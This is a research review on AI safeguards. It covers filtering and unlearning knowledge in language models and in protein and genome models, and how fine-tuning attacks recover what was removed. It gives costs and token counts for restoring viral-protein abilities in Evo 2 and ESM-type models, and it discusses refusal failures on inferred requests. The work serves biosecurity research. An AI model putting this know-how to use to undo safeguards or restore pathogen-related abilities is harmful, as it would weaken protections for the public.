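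The reply in the footnote holds for a single fact stated in an accessible document, but not for work that requires choosing and combining sources or correcting mistakes. How much a filtered model would help with that work is still unknown, because the novices in these studies used ordinary models with the biology already in their weights. A filtered model might search badly, since it may not know the names of the techniques to look for. The open-book experiment did not test search because it supplied the right abstract.

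A direct test would give three groups of novices internet access. The first group would have nothing else, the second would also have a filtered model with a search tool, and the third would have an unfiltered model with the same tool. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the filtered model helps beyond the documents themselves, and comparing the second and third would show how much filtering still protects once search is available.

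### Screening prompts and restricting the library

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep screening user inputs and model outputs because a prompt can restore missing knowledge. They expect this screening to have limits, since the same question can be harmless in one context and harmful in another, and a user can split a harmful request into parts that look innocent. A refusal may also help an attacker by confirming which recipe is dangerous.

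*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measured a related weakness in models' own refusals. When the prompt contained only a harmful request, stated word for word, models gave safe responses 100 per cent of the time on average. When they had to infer the request from scattered information, the rate fell to between 52 and 60 per cent, depending on the kind of reasoning required. Adding a lot of unrelated text brought the average for these inferred requests to 42 per cent. A separate screening system might do better, but a developer who publishes the weights cannot make anyone use it.

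O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for a filtered model's ability to learn from its prompt. Knowledge that could help build a weapon often has legitimate uses, such as vaccine research. A company that keeps its weights private could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a restricted library only for vetted scientists, so that only they get answers based on the library's documents. Circuit breaking would defeat this plan because it stops the model from using the documents even when the user has permission.

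The plan works best for documents that outsiders cannot easily get. If the papers are on the open web, an unvetted user can paste them into the prompt, and the company has to rely on screening again. A library may also be a poor substitute for training when a question requires broad familiarity with a field, as the attempts to teach Python to models whose training data ends in 1930 suggest. The open-book results show that a filtered model can look up an answer, but not how well it can use the whole library to reason about an unfamiliar problem, which a virologist would want to know.

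## Finer filtering, active suppression and removable modules

O'Brien and colleagues kept or dropped whole documents, which is coarse because a page of travel advice, for example, may contain a good paragraph on malaria. Researchers have since tried filtering single tokens, training a model against the forbidden subject during pretraining, and steering the subject into a part of the network that they later delete. Each method beats document filtering on some measure. However, the argument from exclusion requires a model that was never taught the subject, and it is less clear that these models qualify.

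### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They chose medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the closest knowledge to keep. Models this small learn too little about weapons for tests of real hazards to show a difference between filtered and unfiltered versions.

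About 77 per cent of the pages contained at least some medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. A document filter therefore discards about as much non-medical text as medical text, and still leaves medical tokens on most of the pages it keeps.

Rathi and Radford labelled single tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600, which caught whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that reads text both forwards and backwards, because a word such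 as "virus" can belong to medicine or computing, depending on the words around it.

They tried two ways of using the marks. Suppose the classifier marks "anticoagulant" in the sentence "The doctor gave the sailor an anticoagulant and a blanket". With *loss masking*, the model reads the whole sentence, but training ignores its guess at the marked word. *Token removal* also replaces the word with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Loss masking keeps the sentence intact, but the model may still learn something about anticoagulants because it reads the word while learning to predict "blanket".

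Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how well each model predicted medical papers. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They converted the loss into a slowdown:

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

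These ratios reflect much smaller proportional differences in loss. If, for illustration, ten times as much computation cut the loss by a tenth, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 50 per cent higher, and a slowdown of 30 a loss about 17 per cent higher. The 7,000 figure also seems to rely on extrapolation. With the amount of text growing in proportion to model size, the largest model needed roughly 900 times the computation of the smallest, so a model with a 7,000th of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any in the series.

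Other tests confirm that the filtering worked. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams, slightly worse than before in biology, and about the same in unrelated subjects. Rathi and Radford also had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the models' answers to common health questions. Token filtering made correct answers ten times rarer by one figure in the paper and up to twenty times rarer by another, while document filtering had a milder effect. Asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained on filtered documents mentioned contaminated food but got the details wrong.

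They then fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until each predicted held-out papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same with a model unlearned with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher medical loss than the others, but its loss fell steeply within a couple of steps.

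The classifier marked the same tokens for loss masking and for removal, but the model trained with loss masking recovered with less than a quarter as much fine-tuning as the removal model. It may have learned something about medical words from having them in its input, or the removal model may have had to adapt to words that had rarely appeared in its training data. In either case, a developer who uses loss masking can't say that the model was never exposed to the text.

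Token removal is closer to data exclusion, except that the model still trains on the tokens the classifier misses. The classifier's labels differed from the reference labels on about 11 per cent of test tokens, and the reference labels were imperfect too. When Rathi and Radford added random errors, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by removing more tokens. A large enough model still learns the retained subjects from what remains, but it loses some general performance.

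Delaying loss masking until 40 per cent of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the later, specialist text therefore loses much of the benefit.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model has to know a subject to recognise and decline questions about it. They trained their chat models to refuse health questions while still answering everyday instructions. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and rarely refused anything else. With loss masking, refusals were slightly less common than for the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

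Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model has an easy task because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This also limits what a developer can teach it to refuse. Simple classifiers using the activations of token-filtered models could separate medicine from everything else, but did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably not to answer neurology questions while refusing questions about pathogens.

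### Training against the subject

In *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL found a use for the documents that a filter removes. They too chose medicine as the target domain, and they trained models with 113 million to just over a billion parameters. They first removed the documents that looked most medical, up to 20 per cent of all tokens. On a test set, this caught 99 per cent of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical.

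They then used the most clearly medical of those documents as negative examples. Training normally moves the weights in the direction that makes a text more predictable. After every 50 normal steps on the permitted text, Glarou and Jaggi took one step in the opposite direction on medical text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

normal step: weights ← weights − η × gradient of the loss on permitted text

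suppression step: weights ← weights + c × η × gradient of the loss on medical text

Here η is the step size, and c sets the strength of the suppression. They used c = 5 for most models and c = 3 for the largest. The extra steps added about 2 per cent to the computation.

To measure recovery, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed until it predicted held-out papers as well as a model trained on everything. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions. They applied RMU on top of filtering, so its row does not show how RMU would perform alone.

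| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token removal | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, adding suppression to filtering raised the number of fine-tuning tokens an attacker needed twentyfold, to 2.09 million. It did little damage to general knowledge and only slightly more damage to biology knowledge than filtering alone. The attack was still tiny, at about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data, and took about 50 steps of fine-tuning, compared with two or three for filtering alone.

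It would be wrong to describe a DETER model as never taught, because its developer kept medical text out of ordinary training but then trained on some of it in reverse. The finished weights therefore depend on that text. At a billion parameters, filtering made the correct next token in a PubMed paper about a fifth less probable on average, while suppression made it about 3,000 times less probable. A model that simply lacked medical knowledge would predict poorly, but it would not be expected to give the correct token such a low probability.

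A very high loss is poor evidence that a capability will be hard to recover. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and in one variant Glarou and Jaggi let the normal and suppression steps share them. The finished models predicted medical text much worse than those with separate averages, and they also did much worse on biology text. But nearly all of the extra loss on medical text disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, so a developer who looked only at the finished models would have picked the wrong one.

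The developer of a DETER model therefore has to rely on recovery tests, as with post-training removal, and so far those tests cover one kind of attack. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned only on PubMed, not on unrelated text, which undid circuit breaking but not filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. Since a DETER model's training set is also filtered, fine-tuning on unrelated text should at worst restore the capability to about the level of a model with filtering alone, but someone should test this.

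### What counts as recovery

The 0.10 million tokens that undid document filtering are hard to reconcile with some of the claims made for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, repeats the finding that filtered models of 6.9 billion parameters resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, about 3,000 times as much text. Maiwald and colleagues write that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more computation to undo than post-training methods, citing both O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford. But for fine-tuning, Rathi and Radford report factors of only 1.5 for document filtering and 13 for token removal. Their figure of 7,000 is for pretraining and doesn't measure how hard it is to put the knowledge back.

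Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers on a biology exam, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers. Besides medical facts, those papers contain ordinary grammar, stock phrases and a standard order of sections, most of which a filtered model can already predict. It therefore starts only slightly behind the unfiltered model, and a few steps of training on PubMed can close the gap without teaching it much medicine.

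Glarou and Jaggi's data support this explanation. For models of up to 521 million parameters, they stopped the attack as soon as the PubMed loss had recovered and then tested the models on medical questions. They measured the loss on the correct answer relative to a model trained on the unfiltered data. A value of +1.54 means that each token of the correct answer was typically about 4.7 times less probable than for that model.

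| Method (521M parameters) | Answer loss before fine-tuning | Answer loss once PubMed loss had recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token removal | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +5.33 | +2.32 |

By the study's main measure, the filtered model had fully recovered after 0.12 million tokens, but its ability to answer medical questions had not recovered and was slightly worse than before. So it would be a mistake to tell a policymaker that someone can undo document filtering in three steps, at least if the concern is what the model knows.

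The contrast is clearest with RMU. Before fine-tuning, the model with both filtering and RMU did far worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. By the time its PubMed loss had recovered, its score had risen almost to the filtered model's level. RMU had hidden the medical knowledge that got past the filter, and a little fine-tuning uncovered it, but the model still lacked the knowledge that the filter had kept out.

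How DETER compares with token removal also depends on the measure. On PubMed loss, DETER took nine times as many tokens to undo as token removal did at a billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi then continued the attack on their two largest models, up to 16 million tokens for the billion-parameter one. By the end, the DETER models still scored lower on medical questions than the document-filtered models, as a developer would want, but the token-removal models scored about as low. Token removal caught up with DETER sooner in the larger model. If medical answers are what matters, token removal, which is much simpler, may work about as well against a persistent attacker.

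Even two studies that both use text loss can differ by a factor of about 700. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without the biology articles. It then needed 85 million tokens of biology articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model of about the same size needed 0.12 million tokens. The results probably differ because Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of the kind of article used in the test, so the filtered model had a lot to catch up on. Glarou and Jaggi trained on web pages and tested on research papers, so their unfiltered model had trained on less text in the style of the test.

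Text loss gives a precise number even for small models, but it reflects style as well as knowledge. Exam accuracy is a closer measure of knowledge, but it can't show which of two models knows less once both score near guessing. In Rathi and Radford's tests, document and token filtering looked fairly similar on exams but showed a large difference in free answers. Free answers are also the closest to how someone would use the model. However, none of these studies reports free answers after fine-tuning, which is the test an inability claim about an open-weight model would most need.

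### Knowledge that a developer can delete

All of these filters depend on a classifier, and the model learns normally from any hazardous text the classifier misses. *Gradient routing* is meant to reduce the damage from such mistakes. It lets the model learn from hazardous text but directs the learning into weights that the developer deletes afterwards.

Shilov and colleagues' version is called selective gradient masking. In the Wikipedia model, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology, along with one of its 32 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

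- On text labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, and the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- On unlabelled text, the whole network runs and every weight can change.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Hazardous text that is mistakenly left unlabelled can still change the ordinary weights. But once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the subject, the model relies on them to predict such text, so they receive most of the correction. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues looked for it by measuring how large a correction different texts produced in each group of weights. Target text produced much larger corrections in the reserved weights than other text did. In the ordinary weights, however, both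 kinds of text produced corrections of similar size, so the measurement explains only part of the effect.

The effect on the finished model was easier to see. In their experiment with Spanish stories, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. That came to 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it:

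leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns from every missed token as normal. With the tested method, leakage stayed at or below 0.02 even when 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell steadily as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the labelling errors came from a real classifier. The model trained with selective gradient masking lost more knowledge of biology than one trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and it kept more knowledge of those three related subjects. It needed 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

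Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each restricted subject. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Because each of the four subjects' modules can be switched on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each. A developer could serve the version with virology to a vaccine laboratory and the one without it to the public.

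GRAM also handles missing labels well. Roland and colleagues trained models of 400 million parameters with labels on only half of the text, then compared their predictions on the restricted subjects with those of an ordinary model at different points in its training. GRAM with all its modules deleted did as well as the ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, and the filtered model did as well as it 85 per cent of the way through. So with half the labels missing, deletion removed more than filtering did. But 60 per cent is still far from zero, again because a model can predict much of a specialist text without the specialist knowledge.

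Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, built an image generator on a similar principle, with a detachable branch for unwanted content.

### Is deletion equivalent to exclusion?

A GRAM model whose virology module has been deleted was still trained on virology papers. If those papers had changed only the deleted weights, the remaining model would be close to one never taught the subject. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary by Anthropic, one of the organisations involved in the research, describes the process in roughly this way, with the general weights frozen whenever the model reads text on a restricted subject.

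The settings in the paper are looser, because in the main experiments on real text the shared weights also learned from about half of the batches on restricted subjects. Roland and colleagues chose this because the shared weights gain something useful from such text. In a small model trained on children's stories, they varied the fraction from none to all. General performance improved as the fraction rose, but so did performance on the deleted topics. When the shared weights learned from every batch, a little fine-tuning almost fully restored performance on the deleted topics.

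The case for equivalence therefore depends on tests. In the main story experiment, a GRAM model with a topic deleted predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model did 77 per cent of the way through its training. For a model trained without the topic, the figure was 78 per cent. After brief fine-tuning on 128 stories per topic, the figures rose to 86 and 87 per cent, with no real difference between the two models. A model treated with a post-training unlearning method rose from 84 to 98 per cent in the same test, so the test could detect suppression.

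Results on real text are similar. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM stayed close to filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both before and after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per subject. Shilov and colleagues ran a much longer attack on their smaller model. Recovering biology knowledge took 92 million tokens after either deletion or strict filtering, but only 13 million after RMU. This is good evidence that deletion differs from removal that only hides a capability.

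This is weaker evidence that deleting a module works as well as excluding the data for a real hazard. Both groups measured text loss, which has the problems already described, and neither tested whether the model could answer questions. Roland and colleagues chose half a million tokens to represent an attacker with limited means, and they expect even filtered models to recover partly under a larger attack. They also don't know whether later stages such as instruction tuning would preserve the separation between modules.

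This applies only if the developer also deletes the module. On a company's own servers, the virology module would probably remain in place, switched off for most users. Roland and colleagues show that turning it back up restores the model's ability in the subject to its normal level. An inability claim about that system would therefore depend on the company's access controls. For an open-weight release, the company would have to remove the module before publishing the model.

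Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler design that keeps the argument from exclusion intact. They trained a base model on filtered text only, then froze it and trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each restricted subject. With complete labels, this design performed about as well as filtering and GRAM. The add-ons worked less well when combined, and missing labels hurt this design as much as they hurt filtering. But its developer, unlike a GRAM developer, could publish the base model and truthfully say that it had never trained on anything labelled as virology.

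Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any production model and may never do so. It also says that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor deletion can separate them.

### What happens in larger models

Rathi and Radford agree with Roland and colleagues that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models is wider when the models are larger, at least before fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, whereas virology makes up more of what a larger unfiltered model learns from virology papers, and a filtered model cannot learn that elsewhere.

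Rathi and Radford's filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. The wider gap at larger sizes therefore does not mean that larger filtered models have less medical knowledge. An inability claim is about what a model can do, so the gap between it and an unfiltered model of the same size is only indirect evidence for the claim.

The results after fine-tuning seem to conflict. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, larger filtered models were harder to restore. But the attacker had the same half-million tokens at every size, while the virology in the unfiltered model's training data grew from about 2.4 million tokens to about 250 million, so the attacker's data fell from a fifth of that amount to a five-hundredth. Rathi and Radford let the attack run until the filtered model caught up, and found that larger models needed less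 fine-tuning relative to their pretraining. In *DETER*, the largest filtered model needed slightly fewer tokens than the smallest, even in absolute terms. These results don't show that filtering will become harder to undo for an attacker whose resources grow with the models.

Suppression did become harder to undo as models got larger. Reversing it took five times as many tokens in the largest DETER model as in the smallest. This trend is promising, but it comes from only four models, each pretrained once, and from the measure on which DETER does best.

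Larger models may learn more from data that leaks through a filter, as Shilov and colleagues warned. Rathi and Radford see a similar risk in examples that a search tool supplies, and suggest that the benefits of filtering might therefore grow with scale and then shrink. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering. Gradient routing may help if its leakage keeps falling as models grow, but Shilov and colleagues measured that trend only up to 64 million parameters.

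The largest model in any of these studies has 5 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. It is smaller than the *Deep Ignorance* models and trained on less than a fifth as much text. Shilov and colleagues describe their own models as orders of magnitude smaller than frontier systems and treat the results as a proof of concept. The target domains were also much larger than a real hazard would be. Biology made up almost 4 per cent of the Wikipedia text, and Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus to get rid of medicine. Removing knowledge specific to a weapon would discard far less text, but it would be harder to train a classifier to recognise that knowledge from examples.

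Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. It may not need one, since recognising virology is easier than doing it, and Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier can improve on the labels of a weaker one. But they tested this only with classifiers of at most a few hundred million parameters, on a subject that has a very large literature.

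## Viral sequences left out of biological models

Public databases of proteins and genomes record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove the viral ones mostly by looking up their labels. Filtering web text requires a classifier because most pages have no reliable subject label. Biological models are therefore a cleaner test of data exclusion than language models.

### What the models learn and what developers leave out

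A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in a 20-letter alphabet. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings with some letters hidden, and learns to predict the hidden letters from the rest. A genome model works in a similar way on the four letters of DNA, often by predicting the next letter. Because evolution tends to weed out harmful changes, the surviving sequences contain information about which changes a protein tolerates. A trained protein model can therefore estimate the effect of a mutation without any laboratory data:

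score = log p(mutated letter) − log p(original letter)

A very negative score suggests that the mutation damages the protein. These predictions are useful for designing drugs and vaccines, but they might also help someone modify a virus.

Developers usually release these models with open weights, and the models cannot refuse requests because they do not converse with users. The training data is therefore the obvious place for a safeguard. However, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards for only 1.4 per cent of biological models other than large language models.

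Two of the best-known exceptions are ESM3-open and Evo 2. ESM3-open is a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters from the company EvolutionaryScale. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers found the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only slightly worse for other proteins.

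Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute and its partners, with versions of 7 and 40 billion parameters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues write in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained the model without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The model predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When prompted for the genomes of human viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*.

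These results fit the claim that filtering worked, but there is no otherwise identical version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data to compare against. Viral proteins might be difficult for any model of this kind, in which case the filter did not cause the weakness.

### Filtered and unfiltered twins

Maiwald and colleagues trained the matched protein models that had been missing. They used the design of ESM-2, an earlier and widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on about 49.5 million protein sequences and each of the others on the same collection with a different set of viral proteins removed. The sets were nested, so each filter in the table also removed everything listed below it.

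| Removed from training | Share of the sequences |
|---|---|
| All viral proteins, plus close relatives from other organisms | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

At 3 billion parameters, the researchers could afford only the unfiltered model and the two broadest filters.

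They tested the models on three tasks. The first was to predict hidden amino acids in proteins held out from training. The second was to predict the effects of mutations, using published experiments in which laboratories made many variants of a protein and measured how well each one worked. The researchers evaluated these predictions by the rank correlation between the model's scores and the measurements, which is 1 if both put the variants in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The third was to predict which distant parts of a protein's chain touch when it folds.

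The next table gives the effect of removing all viral proteins, with the first task measured by loss.

| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins | Change in rank correlation, viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A rise of 0.173 means that the largest filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16 per cent lower than its twin. Removing the close relatives as well widened the difference to about 23 per cent. The changes in rank correlation at the three smallest sizes are too small to distinguish from zero. The fall of 0.124 at the largest size is substantial because the unfiltered model was itself not very good at the task. On viral experiments that the researchers held back for another test, the most strictly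 filtered model had a correlation of 0.141, and the published figures imply about 0.26 for its unfiltered twin.

Filtering had almost no effect on non-viral proteins. Loss on them changed by at most 0.008 at any model size, and the rank correlation by less than 0.009. In the folding task, the largest filtered model became 2.8 percentage points less accurate on viral proteins and 0.6 points more accurate on non-viral ones. Few of the text filters came close to such a clean separation, probably in part because viral proteins made up less than 1 per cent of the data, so removing them left the model with nearly everything it needed for the rest.

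As with language models, the gap between filtered models and their unfiltered counterparts widened with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it.

The gap also grew throughout training at the two largest sizes. Maiwald and colleagues stopped after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, so the gap might be wider in a fully trained model. They trained each model only once, so the differences between sizes are somewhat uncertain.

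### One family accounts for most of the loss

The added loss was spread very unevenly across viruses. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the added loss in the 3-billion-parameter model. The next largest share, 6.6 per cent, came from Picornaviridae.

Mutation effects were similarly uneven. The table gives the results for the same model, trained without any viral proteins.

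| Virus family | Experiments | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae, which includes influenza | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae, which infect bacteria | 5 | −0.010 |
| All viral experiments | 31 | −0.124 |

The six experiments on Retroviridae account for more than half of the total fall. Without them, the average change would be about −0.07. Retroviridae is also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering did any damage. The change for Flaviviridae was large too, but it is based on three experiments and its margin of error includes zero.

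Filtering might barely reduce performance on a viral family because the unfiltered model already predicted that family poorly. The filtered model may then be weak on the family, but not because of the filter. As evidence for this explanation, the unfiltered models predicted Retroviridae much better than any other family, and in the two largest models, families that the unfiltered version predicted well tended to lose more from filtering.

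Alternatively, the filtered model may have kept the ability by learning it from other proteins. Filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of its fitness, which depends on how well the protein does its job for the virus. This makes sense because viral proteins fold according to the same chemistry as all others, so a model trained without viral data can still learn a good deal about stability from the proteins of bacteria and mice.

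A developer who reported only the average fall of 0.124 would therefore suggest some protection for influenza, even though the filtered model did about as well there as one trained on influenza proteins. Readers could tell a weak model from one that kept its ability only if the developer published the filtered model's own score for each family and task.

The exclusion also impaired the model less on officially listed dangerous pathogens than on other viruses that infect humans. At 650 million parameters, removing all viral proteins raised the loss by 0.361 on the unlisted viruses, 0.070 on listed pathogens other than influenza A, and 0.008 on influenza A.

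### What it cost to restore the average

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. They counted a model as recovered when its average score matched that of its unfiltered counterpart. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the most expensive recovery took between 12 and 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The range is wide because they tested that model at only four points during this training. Mutation prediction recovered sooner, at a cost of about $16 to $23.

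The attack used at most 1.31 billion tokens, about 0.4 per cent of the pretraining total. A run of similar size in *Deep Ignorance* achieved only a partial recovery. The two studies differ in many ways, including how much of the excluded data the attack restored. The protein models were trained on essentially all of it, while the *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on a set of papers far smaller than what the filter had removed.

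The models recovered fully on average, but not in every experiment. On a second set of 45 viral experiments, some models still scored below their twins after the attack, by up to 0.136 in rank correlation. That gap is larger than the average drop that filtering caused in the largest model on the main set, so a few abilities may have remained well below normal. The attack also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with what they regained.

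The cost of recovery rose with model size, from less than 15 cents for the two smallest models to about $15 at 650 million parameters and up to $79 at 3 billion. Larger models improved more per step, but they had more to regain, and each step needed more computation. They also needed a larger share of the pretraining data to recover, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found for text. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

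The largest model in EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* has 98 billion parameters, about 33 times as many as the largest one tested. As a rough extrapolation, recovery at that size would cost about $1,500 to $2,600 if the cost grew in proportion to size, or $50,000 to $84,000 if it grew with the square of size. The higher range would deter many individuals but few organisations. Both estimates are weakly supported because they are based on only five sizes of one model family.

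The study also trained the largest models on laboratory measurements for non-viral proteins alone, which the filter had never excluded. This closed 63 per cent of the filtered model's gap to the original unfiltered model on the viral experiments held back for testing, and 33 per cent on a stricter set of viral experiments with no proteins related to the training data.

The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two models narrowed only from about 0.12 to 0.09. The filtered model seems to have learned more about mutations in general, without uncovering hidden knowledge of viruses, so the resemblance to the way unrelated text undid circuit breaking is probably superficial. The filtered model behaved like one that was never taught about viruses, but it still became more useful for the excluded task.

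### Evo 2 after release

Two studies from late 2025 tested the filter on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how far what the model learned from the viruses in the fine-tuning data also applied to other viruses. It applied readily to close relatives. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one processor, the model predicted an unseen species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on.

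The improvement spread much less between genera (groups of related species). In one virus family, predictions for an unseen genus improved but stayed worse than for the harmless DNA. In another, they did not improve significantly. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar limit when they removed only some virus families from protein models, since the damage stayed mostly within those families. An attacker probably needs some of the excluded sequences from fairly close relatives of the target virus, but may not need every excluded sequence.

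Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations in human viruses. Its rank correlation rose from 0.034 before fine-tuning to 0.164 after about 29 processor-hours of fine-tuning. This was close to the result for ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered out these viruses, but that is a low bar because ESM-2 is itself poor at this task.

Their most surprising result came from a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the internal activations of Evo 2 without fine-tuning. The probe's predictions of the same kind of measurement had a correlation of 0.159 with the laboratory results, almost as high as after fine-tuning. So Evo 2's activations contained information useful for the task even though its ordinary output was almost useless.

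Wei, Siegel and Henderson read too much into this result when they treat it, in a blog post about the study called *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, as evidence that dangerous knowledge had in some cases never truly gone. The probe was trained on laboratory measurements of viral proteins, so it added information about viruses that the model lacked. As a control, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general language model with no special training on genomes. Evo 2 did 53 per cent better, which puts the language model's score at about 0.10. A good part of the signal therefore came from the measurements and the fitting. The rest may reflect general knowledge of genes and proteins, which Evo 2 could have learned from permitted data.

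*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) found that ESM3-open's activations separated viral proteins from cellular ones, even though the model was trained without viral sequences. Recognising that a protein looks unusual is much easier than predicting what a mutation would do to it. The paper suggests that this separation could help with screening for viral sequences.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) compared the original Evo 2 with a version fine-tuned on viruses that infect humans and a control fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so blind guessing scores 4. On 12 viral genomes that none of the versions had trained on, the original scored 3.83, the control 3.73 and the version trained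 on human viruses 3.55. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so these scores can't be the main evidence that knowledge had spread to new viruses.

Black and colleagues tested the models on the virus that causes COVID-19, which was also absent from the fine-tuning data. The models had to rank mutations by whether they would help the virus escape antibodies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original and the control did no better than chance, the version trained on human viruses scored 0.59, and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. Black and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can partly restore the excluded capabilities, and their results support this. They had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process, which may have lowered its scores.

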